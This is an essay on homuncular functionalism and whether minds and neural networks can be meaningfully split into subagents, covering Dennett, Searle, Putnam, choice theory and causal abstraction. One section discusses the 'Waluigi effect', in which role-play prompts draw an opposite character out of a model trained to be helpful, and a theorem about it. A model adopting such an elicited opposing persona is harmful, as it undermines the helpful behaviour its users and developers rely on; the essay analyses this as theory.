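The clock is a good example of homuncular functionalism's first condition. A fusee is a cone-shaped pulley that evens out the pull of the spring as it unwinds, and it helps to explain how the clock keeps time because the fusee itself does something other than keep time. Dennett agrees with Bennett and Hacker that parts of the brain lack full-blown beliefs, but they disagree about whether mental words are useful for describing what the parts do have.

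Dennett answers that the parts have diminished, "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of mental capacities. A young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor while knowing little about doctors. In a passage that Bennett and Hacker quote, he suggests that part of someone's brain might have the same sort of half-belief about a nearby open door.

Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can at least say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to his office, while part of a brain can do neither. They ask whether a sort of belief gives the part a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They complain that a neuroscientist learns nothing from hearing that the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, "sort of remembers". They challenge Dennett to describe an experiment showing that the girl's prefrontal cortex sort of believes the cat is under the sofa.

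An experiment could come close. A neuroscientist might look for cells in the girl's brain that start firing when the cat runs under the sofa, keep firing while it is out of sight, and stop when the girl looks and finds no cat. She might then silence the cells and see whether the girl searches somewhere else. Bennett and Hacker would presumably say that the girl's belief depends on these cells but that the cells believe nothing. Dennett could accept every finding and still say that the cells sort of believe. They would then be arguing only about the word "believe". The useful information is what the cells do, which is to keep a record of something out of sight and correct it, though they may be unable to use that record for anything except searching.

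Balderas Rosas states the problem as a dilemma. If Dennett applies mental words to the brain, he commits the mereological fallacy, and if he doesn't, he can't take the intentional stance towards it. She thinks the way the intentional stance and the design stance work together resolves the dilemma. The mental description specifies the task, and the account of the design explains how the parts carry it out. This fits the imagined experiment, where the neuroscientist uses "believing that the cat is under the sofa" to work out what to look for, and the explanation comes from the recordings.

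Figdor objects that Dennett's answer prevents any evidence from showing that a part has the same capacity as the whole. If scientists ascribe memory to a neural circuit, a homuncular functionalist can always reply that it isn't real memory, whatever they have found. This objection is fair against anyone who says only that the circuit "sort of" remembers. It loses its force once the theorist lists the features of memory that he thinks the circuit lacks, because experimenters might find them all. If they did, he would have to admit that the circuit remembers in the full sense, but he could keep the rest of his theory if someone explained how the circuit does it.

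*The Nonsense View*, a chapter of Figdor's book *Pieces of Mind*, adds that neuroscientists who know of Bennett and Hacker's criticism do not endorse it. An argument that rests on the proper use of words is weaker when it does not persuade the people who use those words most, although scientists can be wrong about their own concepts.

### Who reads the zeros and ones?

Dennett's homunculi get stupider until the last ones only have to say yes or no, or handle a 0 or a 1. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle objected that even these need an intelligent reader.

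Searle used the example of a computer that multiplies six by eight. The top homunculus knows how to multiply. Below him is one who can only add, and who gets the answer by repeated addition. Stupider ones convert the numbers into binary notation, and the stupidest just print a zero or erase a one. Searle asked what makes anything at the bottom a zero or a one. The circuit contains voltages, and engineers decide which voltage counts as which digit. A computer's makers and its user supply the interpretation, but a brain has no such user. He wrote that we might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they could function as chairs only for someone who treated them as chairs.

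A simple device shows how much of this is right. It outputs 7 volts when both inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise.

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 7 volts means 1 | If 7 volts means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

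On the first reading the device computes "and", since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. On the second it computes "or", since it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. No measurement of the device alone could show which reading is correct.

A defender of Dennett can reply that the voltages have the same effects under either reading, or under none. If the output is connected to a motor that shuts a door at 7 volts, the door will shut when both inputs are at 7 volts, whatever anyone calls them. An engineer can confirm this by changing one input and watching the door. Signals in a brain likewise affect other cells and eventually muscles, so the rest of the body takes the place of the user. On this view, "zero" and "one" are just convenient names for physical states, and a theorist has discharged the last homunculus when he reaches a part whose causes and effects physics can explain.

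Searle foresaw some of this. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation that required the right causal relations among a program's states could probably exclude the absurd result that a wall runs any program. But he thought that a pattern of causes becomes a computation only when somebody interprets it as one, and that without the interpretation only ordinary biology is left. He cited a classic study of the frog's visual system, which described the cells entirely in terms of anatomy and physiology, with no discussion of what program the frog was running. He added that if we say the visual system computes distances, we could equally say that a nail computes how far to travel into a board.

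The frog example doesn't help him much. The passage he quoted is about cells that respond when a sharp edge moves into view and stops. The physiologists named these cells for their task, calling them "sustained contrast detectors", and a detector is the sort of thing Dennett put in his boxes.

The nail differs from a computer in a way that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting them. How far the nail goes in depends on the blow and the wood, but it has no separate parts that keep track of each. The program in the last section, which found the largest number in a list, has a part that holds the largest number so far. If someone changes that number to 30 halfway through, the program will give 30 as the largest, even though 30 isn't in the list.

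The defenders have the stronger argument about the regress. Searle says that when we take away the interpretation we find "just a physical mechanism", and Dennett needs only a physical mechanism at the lowest level. Meaning is the harder problem, because the motor and the door don't determine whether a voltage is about a number, or about anything at all.

Margolis had raised this problem ten years earlier. Dennett hoped to analyse a person's mental states completely into the workings of the parts. In a passage that Nizami quotes, Margolis replied that "we can make the components as numerous and as simple as we please", but we still have to describe them as handling information. If that description is only a convenient way of talking, it can't explain what real beliefs are. If it is literally true, the theorist has to explain how the parts come to have information.

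Dennett and Lycan could appeal to natural selection. A cell's firing might carry information about edges because it usually occurs when there is an edge, and because this helped the frog's ancestors survive. That may well be the right sort of answer, but it is a theory of meaning they have to add to homuncular functionalism. Dividing a task into smaller ones shows how little intelligence each one needs, but it doesn't explain what makes any part's state about something.

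### Is the end only assumed?

Nizami accuses Attneave and Dennett of assuming the infinite regress away. In one of his arguments, the outermost homunculus controls three functions, the next controls two of these, and the innermost controls one. Nizami points out that the outermost then controls only one function by itself, because the others belong to the homunculi inside it. He takes this to contradict Attneave's scheme because he thinks nested controllers must all have the same responsibilities. But Attneave asked for one new function per layer, which is why the series stops after three.

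Nizami also thinks that Dennett has the order of processing in the brain backwards. If later users of a visual representation have less to do, as Dennett held, the stupidest homunculi should be furthest from the eye. Nizami objects that most physiologists believe processing becomes more sophisticated on the way into the brain. Both claims can be true. In a sorting office, one machine may read a handwritten address and print a bar code on the envelope, so that every later machine has only to read the bar code. The envelope now carries a more useful label, and the later machines have less to do because of it.

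Nizami also objects that even Dennett's simplest homunculi do things that people do, such as saying yes or no or picking the larger of two numbers. This repeats the objections of Searle and Margolis, and the same replies apply. The comparator in the last section, for example, picks the larger number without understanding anything.

He is right that Attneave showed only that the regress ends if the functions can be divided as Attneave proposed. Theorists still have to find out, one capacity at a time, whether human understanding can be divided this way. That is a good reason to ask for actual decompositions, but it is no new reason to think that the regress never ends.

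Nizami would prefer to say that comparing, interpreting and deciding "emerge" from the activity of enormous numbers of neurons, which would make homunculi irrelevant. But emergence comes in several strengths. In the weakest kind he describes, a measure of time emerges from the movement of a clock's gears, and a clockmaker can explain how, gear by gear. In the strongest kind, nobody could derive the new property from the parts even in principle. Nizami suggests that true emergence may be "not merely the uncomprehended but the incomprehensible". If so, calling these abilities emergent ends the regress but leaves them unexplained.

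## Can every agent be described as a group of smaller agents?

Even if Dennett's way of ending the regress works, dividing a mind into smaller agents might tell us nothing about it. If we can divide any agent into whatever pieces we choose, then being able to divide a human mind reveals nothing about human minds. This is a *triviality argument*, which claims that a description is uninformative because it fits every system. Results in mathematics and economics support much of it, at least for descriptions that only have to match an agent's behaviour.

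The simplest result takes one line of algebra. Economists describe an agent's goals with a *utility function* U, which gives each outcome a number, and higher numbers go to outcomes the agent likes better. Let V be any other utility function at all. Then:

U = V + (U − V)

An agent with utility U therefore behaves like two subagents, with utilities V and U − V, who always pick the option with the largest total. Suppose Maria's utilities are 5 for pasta, 3 for soup and 1 for salad. A theorist could divide her into one subagent who cares only about salad, with utilities of 0, 0 and 100, and another with utilities of 5, 3 and −99. Their utilities add up to Maria's. This also works when Maria chooses between gambles, because expected utilities add up in the same way.

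The theorist made up the salad-loving subagent rather than finding it in Maria, then gave the second subagent whatever utilities would cancel it out. He had to know Maria's utilities to work out the second subagent's, so the two subagents can't help him predict what she will order.

### Splitting a probability distribution

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) prove a similar result for agents whose behaviour is partly random. They represent an agent as a probability distribution P, which gives each possible outcome o a probability P(o). This representation suits language models well, because they are neural networks that assign a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next in a text.

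Lee and colleagues combine n subagents, with distributions P₁, …, Pₙ, by means of the *logarithmic pool*:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β₁, …, βₙ are zero or more and add up to 1, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The pool is a weighted geometric average, so any member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it probability zero. It is also the earlier algebra in another form. If log Pᵢ(o) is member i's utility for outcome o, then log P(o) is the weighted average of the members' utilities, minus a constant.

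The theorem covers every agent that gives each of finitely many outcomes a nonzero probability. For any number of subagents from two upwards, and any weights of which at least two are positive, the subagents can be given distributions that pool to exactly the agent's own distribution, P, and that all differ from one another and from P.

Suppose Maria orders pasta, soup and salad with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A theorist wants to describe her as two subagents with equal weights, and he decides that the first should have her tastes in reverse.

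| | Pasta | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First subagent, P₁ (chosen freely) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| P² / P₁ | 1.25 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Second subagent, P₂ (previous row divided by its total, 1.63) | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

With equal weights, P is proportional to the square root of P₁ × P₂, so P₂ has to be proportional to P² / P₁. As a check, multiplying the two subagents' probabilities for each dish and taking square roots gives about 0.39, 0.23 and 0.16. Dividing each by their total gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

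In the general proof, too, the theorist chooses all but one of the subagents, then sets the last so that the group matches the agent. Lee and colleagues also prove that the theorist can fix some of the subagents in advance, give them positive weight, and still complete the group by adding at least two more. So anyone who believes that every agent contains a death wish, or a saint, can always include such a subagent and find others that complete the group.

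With k outcomes, n subagents and fixed weights, the theorist can freely choose (n − 1)(k − 1) numbers. That is two numbers for Maria, and about 450,000 for a language model that has 50,000 possible next tokens and is divided into ten subagents.

Lee and colleagues think that making the subagents differ from one another ensures that the decomposition is "substantive rather than duplicative". This rules out dividing Maria into two copies of herself, but P₁ is still an invention even though it differs a great deal from P₂. P₁ and P₂ are also no simpler than Maria, because describing each of them takes as many numbers as describing her.

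### Requiring every member to gain

Lee and colleagues also study a stricter kind of group, in which every member is better off than it would be alone. They measure a member's welfare by its *log score*, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. The gain for member i is its average score when the group acts, minus its average score when it acts alone:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

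This measure assumes that agents favour the outcomes they consider likely. Lee and colleagues take the idea from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and then acts to make the predictions true. They add that developers train language models to maximise log scores. The assumption doesn't hold for every agent, since a weather forecaster can expect rain without wanting it.

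Both of Maria's subagents fail the test. With natural logarithms, the first loses 0.27 and the second loses 0.58. The first would order salad half the time by itself but gets it only a fifth of the time in the group, and the second gets less pasta than it would order by itself.

No group can pass the test if there are only two outcomes. Let xᵢ be the probability that member i gives to the first outcome, and x the probability in the pool. The gain then simplifies to:

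Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

A member therefore gains only when its favourite outcome becomes more likely. For two members who disagree, x falls between x₁ and x₂. If they have different favourites, both favourites become less likely and both members lose. If they have the same favourite, the member who gave it the higher probability loses. For example, members who give it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 pool to about 0.79, so the first gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25.

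With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. For example, two friends might nearly always want pasta, but one occasionally wants soup and the other occasionally wants salad. Each can hardly stand the dish the other occasionally wants.

| | Pasta | Soup | Salad | Gain for each friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | |
| Second friend | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.1 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | +0.13 |
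| Ordinary average | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | −0.23 |

The pool almost removes the dishes that one friend dislikes, and pasta takes their place. The ordinary average keeps them, because it amounts to tossing a coin to decide which friend orders for both. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging never passes the test, whatever the number of outcomes. They show that each member's gain equals

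Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H, the entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL, which is never negative, measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's. A member can therefore gain only if the group is less spread out than it is. Averaging different distributions makes them more spread out on average, so at least one member must lose.

Unlike the plain theorem, this condition rules out some cases. An agent that gives every outcome the same probability is as spread out as possible, so no division of it can benefit any member. Making slightly altered copies of an agent also can't produce a group in which every member gains. Some sets of subagents can't form such a group whatever weights they have.

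It's less clear that we can learn much about an agent's parts from its passing the test. A member can gain just because the group acts more decisively. Someone who orders pasta 60 percent of the time and soup otherwise would raise her average log score by always ordering pasta, without cooperating with anybody. The condition also doesn't carry over from one level of a hierarchy to the next, so a homuncular functionalist who found a harmonious division at the top level might not find harmony below it. A theorist could split the first friend into two equal halves and give one of them the probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The other half's probabilities would compensate, so the two friends would order as before, but the half given those probabilities would lose 1.64.

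### Luigi and Waluigi

Some people who use language models have noticed that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite character, for example by asking it to play a role. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the nasty counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. Lee and colleagues offer a theorem about it, which rests on these assumptions:

1. The model's distribution P is the logarithmic pool of a fixed list of components, and only their weights change.
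2. The weight of one benevolent component, "Luigi", rises by δ, while all the weights still add up to 1.
3. The model's overall behaviour hardly changes. More exactly, the change in log P has a size of at most ε, where ε is small compared with the push that Luigi's extra weight would give by itself.
4. The changes in weight are small enough for a linear approximation to work.

To compare components, Lee and colleagues take each one's log probabilities and subtract their average, which gives a profile vᵢ of what the component favours and disfavours. A component opposes Luigi if the average of vᵢ × v_Luigi, weighted by P, is negative. Luigi's effect must therefore be cancelled, either by a component that opposes him gaining weight or by one that agrees with him losing it.

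The third assumption implies that something must cancel the push. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers often penalise a model during training for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. But developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behaviour to change, and if it changes enough, nothing has to cancel the push.

Lee and colleagues then consider a special case with a single opposing component, "Waluigi". They conclude that if Luigi gains weight and no component other than Waluigi loses any, Waluigi must gain weight too. This is impossible because the weights must add up to 1, so Waluigi would have to lose weight. Waluigi can grow alongside Luigi only if a third component shrinks, perhaps one that neither agrees with nor opposes Luigi. Waluigi need not grow at all if the model contains two nearly identical helpful components, since one can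 gain weight as the other loses it, leaving the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

They also prove that, for the same permitted change in overall behaviour, bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi does. To apply this, a developer would first have to find such a component in an actual network, and the theorems don't help with that. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the components need not be circuits or personas that anyone could identify inside a trained model, and they call "Luigi" and "Waluigi" "heuristic names for directions or components in the compositional probability model". Since a theorist can choose nearly all the components freely, whether Luigi has an opponent can depend on how the theorist divided the model.

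### How many selves does it take?

Economists came to the same problem through choices that look irrational. Suppose a customer chooses chicken from a menu of steak and chicken, but chooses steak when frog's legs are added. No single ranking of the dishes can produce both choices. These choices violate a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which someone who picks an item from a large menu also picks it from any smaller menu that includes it.

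Two rankings can explain the customer's choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) extended this method to a person with several selves, each with its own ranking. Only one self makes any given choice. They looked for the smallest number of selves that would explain what the person picks from every possible menu.

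With N alternatives, N selves can explain any pattern of choices. Each alternative gets a self that ranks it first, and whatever the person picks, the theorist says afterwards that the self who likes it best was in charge. In fact, N − 1 selves are enough. Let b be an item the person does not pick when everything is available, and give every other item a self that ranks it first and b second. If the person picks something other than b, that item's own self explains the choice. If the person picks b, some other item must be missing from the menu, and the self that ranks the missing item first has b as its next choice.

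Kalai and colleagues also proved that nearly all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 selves when N is large. The number of selves a person needs is therefore informative: with a hundred options, ninety-nine rankings can fit any pattern of choice, while two can fit only a very small share of the possible patterns.

However, the number of selves needed depends heavily on how they are supposed to reach a decision. Describing a tea party guest who always chooses the second-largest of N slices of cake takes log₂ N selves, rounded up, or ten for 1,024 slices. But a single self who likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy explains the pattern better. Describing a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a line from left to right takes more than 9,400 selves when there are 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two selves would be enough if they pulled in opposite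 directions and compromised every time, but their method puts one self in full control of each choice.

They also called their approach crude because counting rankings leaves out other things that make an explanation attractive. The explanation of the customer's dinner is attractive partly because it takes two rankings, but also because a simple rule, whether frog's legs are on the menu, determines which ranking applies. The rule also makes sense, since a restaurant that serves frog's legs may have a better cook.

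Letting the selves compromise typically doesn't make theories of this kind easier to refute, as Ambrus and Rozen (2015) found in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*. In their models, all the selves contribute to every choice through a fixed rule for combining their preferences. Even if a researcher knows the rule exactly, typically no choices could count against the theory unless she also limits the number of selves. The number needed to explain a person's choices is tied to how often those choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), put the usual limit at five selves per violation, or five "reasons" for every "mistake", given an extra assumption about the scale on which the selves measure utility.

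A psychologist who explains each new lapse by adding a new inner self can explain any lapse. If she commits to three selves and a rule for combining them before seeing the data, the data can prove her wrong.

### Committees that need unanimity

The researcher John Wentworth used subagents to explain a different departure from the textbook agent, *incomplete preferences*. An agent's preferences are incomplete if it has no preference between some options and keeps whichever it already has. Wentworth argued that if such an agent never lets itself be exploited, for instance by paying for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, it can be treated as a committee that trades only when every member agrees.

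*Why Not Subagents?*, a later essay by Wentworth and a co-author, gives an example in which John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The pair will swap mushroom for pepperoni, since both of them prefer pepperoni. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. No utility function for the pair can represent this lack of preference as a tie, because anchovy would then tie with both mushroom and pepperoni. That would make mushroom and pepperoni equal, but the pair prefers pepperoni.

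This way of finding subagents is less permissive than the others because requiring unanimity limits what a committee can do. If every member has to prefer each new option to the last, the committee can't trade A for C, C for B and then B for A. A committee that votes by majority can make all three trades. Suppose one member ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three members then prefer C to A, two prefer B to C, and two prefer A to B.

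In the pizza example, a theorist who knows that the committee has only two members and decides unanimously can work out their rankings from its behaviour. At least one member must rank anchovy below mushroom, or the pair would agree to switch from mushroom to anchovy. At least one must rank anchovy above pepperoni, or they would agree to switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The same member can't do both, because both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So one ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and the other ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. If the theorist didn't know the number of members, he couldn't rule out a third who ranks anchovy between pepperoni and mushroom, because at least one of the other two would already veto any switch that this member opposed.

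Wentworth later concluded that such committees tend not to last. John and David both lose out when they are stuck with mushroom, so they have a reason to sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. A random draw decides whether each promise takes effect, with the chances set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which they both prefer. After enough such contracts, the committee behaves like a single agent with one utility function.

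The argument assumes that John and David agree about which trades they are likely to meet, and that they keep their promises. It also assumes that they are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign. The essay acknowledges that this is odd, but suggests that a designer or natural selection might do the planning for them. Where the argument applies, the number of agents in a system can differ from the number an observer would infer from its behaviour. John and David are still two people after they sign, but someone who saw only which pizzas they traded would infer a single agent.

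Kalai and colleagues describe a case where the same thing happens without a contract. Suppose a diner picks the tastiest dish on the menu if its taste scores above 7 out of 10, and otherwise picks the cheapest. A single ranking produces all the same choices, even though the rule sounds like a gourmet and a miser taking turns. The ranking puts the dishes that score above 7 first, in order of taste, and then the rest in order of price.

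### What the number of subagents can show

The results so far answer three questions about an agent: whether at least one division into subagents fits its behaviour, how few subagents are enough, and whether only one division fits. Some division fits so often that we learn almost nothing about the agent by finding one, unless we add a demanding condition such as unanimity or a gain for every subagent.

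The smallest number can carry information, but only if real choices are tidy enough to reveal it. People make mistakes, and if every slip counts as the work of another self, the number goes up for no good reason. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, deals with this by charging for selves and for mistakes together. Her method picks the number of preferences k that minimises

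k + λ × (number of choices left unexplained)

where λ sets how many unexplained choices are worth one extra preference. She tried the idea on an imaginary group of diners choosing among ten main courses. They prefer dishes that are hard to cook when frog's legs are on the menu and easy ones when they aren't, and they sometimes choose badly. One preference explains 47 percent of their choices, two explain 93 percent, and a third adds only 3 points. The sharp drop after the second suggests the right answer, whereas a theorist who insisted on explaining every choice would count six.

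Liang proves that, with enough data and a suitable λ, the method almost certainly finds the true number of preferences. The preferences must lead to different choices often enough for the data to show it, and mistakes must be rare. With five preferences, for example, her proof allows an error rate of at most 10 percent. The proof also assumes that a single preference governs each choice, so the method wouldn't find the two compromising selves of the voter who likes the middle candidate. Liang also applies the method to a study of 500 subjects' purchases, where the different preferences may belong to different people rather than to selves within one person.

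Uniqueness is much rarer. Liang shows that most sets of preferences allow exactly the same choices as some other set, so even a researcher with unlimited, error-free data couldn't tell which set a person had. Suppose a person has three selves, who rank three items A > B > C, A > C > B, and C > B > A. Removing the second self wouldn't change which choices the person could make, because the first or third self would always make the same choice as the second.

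If the researcher also knows the circumstances of each choice, such as whether frog's legs were on the menu, Liang's method can recover the preferences themselves under certain conditions. Extra information could help in Maria's case too. Her behaviour fits endless pairs of subagents because the theorist can invent the first one. If a neuroscientist could measure the first subagent and its weight in Maria's brain without using her orders, the formula would allow only one possible second subagent. The neuroscientist could then look for it and might find that it isn't there.

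## Can every neural network be read as running any set of parts?

Many different sets of subagents can produce the same behaviour, so finding out which parts a system really has requires looking inside it. That helps only if the system's internals fit some descriptions better than others. Philosophers have argued that they don't, at least for rocks and walls, and researchers have recently proved something similar about neural networks.

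### The rock and the wall

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs every program of a certain simple kind. The programs are *finite-state automata*, which consist of a list of states and rules for which state comes next. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

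1. Consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Let s₁ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇.
3. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

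The same trick works for any automaton that takes no input, because the theorist can group the rock's states to match whatever series of states the automaton goes through. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one. Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would also be running any program that the brain runs.

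Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only a single run of the automaton, whose rules also cover what it would do in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside both of Putnam's groups, whereas a real alternating machine would have kept alternating. An automaton may also have states that it doesn't enter on a particular run, and nothing in Putnam's groups corresponds to those.

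Chalmers then showed how to repair the argument. Suppose one part of the rock acts as a clock, stepping through a series of states whatever happens around it, and another acts as a dial, staying wherever someone sets it. The theorist can match the clock readings with the dial at 1 to the automaton's states in the run that actually happens, the readings with the dial at 2 to its states in a run that starts from some unused state, and so on. Every rule of the automaton then holds reliably, so any system with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each state can lead to only one other.

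Putnam also made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, that any system with the right outputs runs every automaton that produces the same outputs. Chalmers found that this holds if the system has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. For example, one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If the first machine records its inputs, a theorist can do the prime test, work out which state the second machine would be in, and label the record as that state. The first machine then counts as testing for primes, even though it did none of the testing itself.

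Chalmers's solution was the *combinatorial state automaton*, in which each state is a list of substates. A physical system that runs the automaton must have a separate region for each substate. Ten substates with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, and every combination must lead to the right next one, even if it doesn't normally occur. A simple record of past inputs has no parts that affect one another in this way, so few systems will meet the condition by accident.

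Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects this solution's appeal to what a system would have done. Chalmers himself mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin that raises a similar doubt. Blocking a connection that a system isn't using at the moment changes what the system would have done, but it seems strange that this could change what the system is experiencing. The puzzle is about consciousness, though, and anyone explaining behaviour has good reason to care what a system would do in other circumstances. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, objects that even on Chalmers's account, one system can run several automata at once. A simple example is the device that computes either "and" or "or", depending on which voltage counts as 1.

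Chalmers decided against the more obvious objection that Putnam's groups of states are unnatural, because he knew of no objective way to tell natural states from unnatural ones. The same difficulty comes up with neural networks.

### Swapping parts between runs

Researchers can rerun a neural network under different conditions, which nobody can do with a rock's seven minutes, because they can record every activation and set it to any value. An *intervention* is setting a variable inside a system to a chosen value and observing what changes. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network.

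Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task from psychology. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the relation within the first pair is the same as within the second. For two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, the answer is "same", because both pairs match. The answer is also "same" for a diamond and a circle followed by a smile and a frown, because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is "different". People and chimpanzees can do the task, but pigeons and other primates have not succeeded.

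A psychologist might guess that a successful subject works out three things:

- B₁: whether the first pair matches
- B₂: whether the second pair matches
- C: whether B₁ and B₂ agree

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that does this, slightly adapted here. The inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ stand for the four pictures and are each 0 or 1. As before, f(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

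h₁ = f(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = f(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = f(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = f(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = f(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = f(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = f(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = f(h₃ + h₄)

y = f(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

The network's answer is "same" if y is 0 and "different" otherwise.

| First pair | Second pair | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Same |
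| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Same |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | Different |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | Different |

In the network, B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂, which are equal when the first pair matches and unequal when it doesn't. Likewise, h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂. An experimenter can test this by running the network on the first row of the table and replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values from the third row, 1 and 0. The network then computes y = 0.01 and outputs "different", although both pairs in its input match. The algorithm gives the same output when B₁ is changed from "match" to "no match" and B₂ is left alone.

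Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A network that had memorised the sixteen possible answers would get every question right but might not contain any neurons that pass this test.

Trained networks rarely divide so neatly, because one neuron often contributes to several things. Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, p and q, and one neuron holds p + q while another holds p − q. Neither neuron stands for p or q alone, but half their sum is p and half their difference is q. An *alignment map* is a function that translates activations into variables like these. It must be reversible so that an experimenter can translate the activations, swap one variable and translate back. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on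 the same-or-different task and found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. They found a match after rotating the activations, a simple linear operation much like the one that recovers p and q.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, that agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, a researcher has to assign each one its own separate block of the network, or of the translated activations.

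### Matching any network to any algorithm

Rotations are simple, but the definition of causal abstraction allows maps of any complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on complexity, a map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them all in a numbered list. This is true of texts and of digital images.
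2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certainly true of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, before training begins, ignoring rounding errors.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output. This can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but language models seem able to produce every word in practice.
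4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first stage covers the activations that occur when the network runs normally. Each input produces different activations, so a map can turn them into variables that each hold a code number for the whole input. The whole input determines the correct value of B₁, so a table listing that value for each code number is enough to "find" B₁ in the network.

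The second stage deals with swaps, which leave one variable holding the code number of one input while the rest hold the code number of another. This combination never occurs in normal running, so the mathematician can choose which activations it translates back into, and picks ones that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that there are always enough of these activations.

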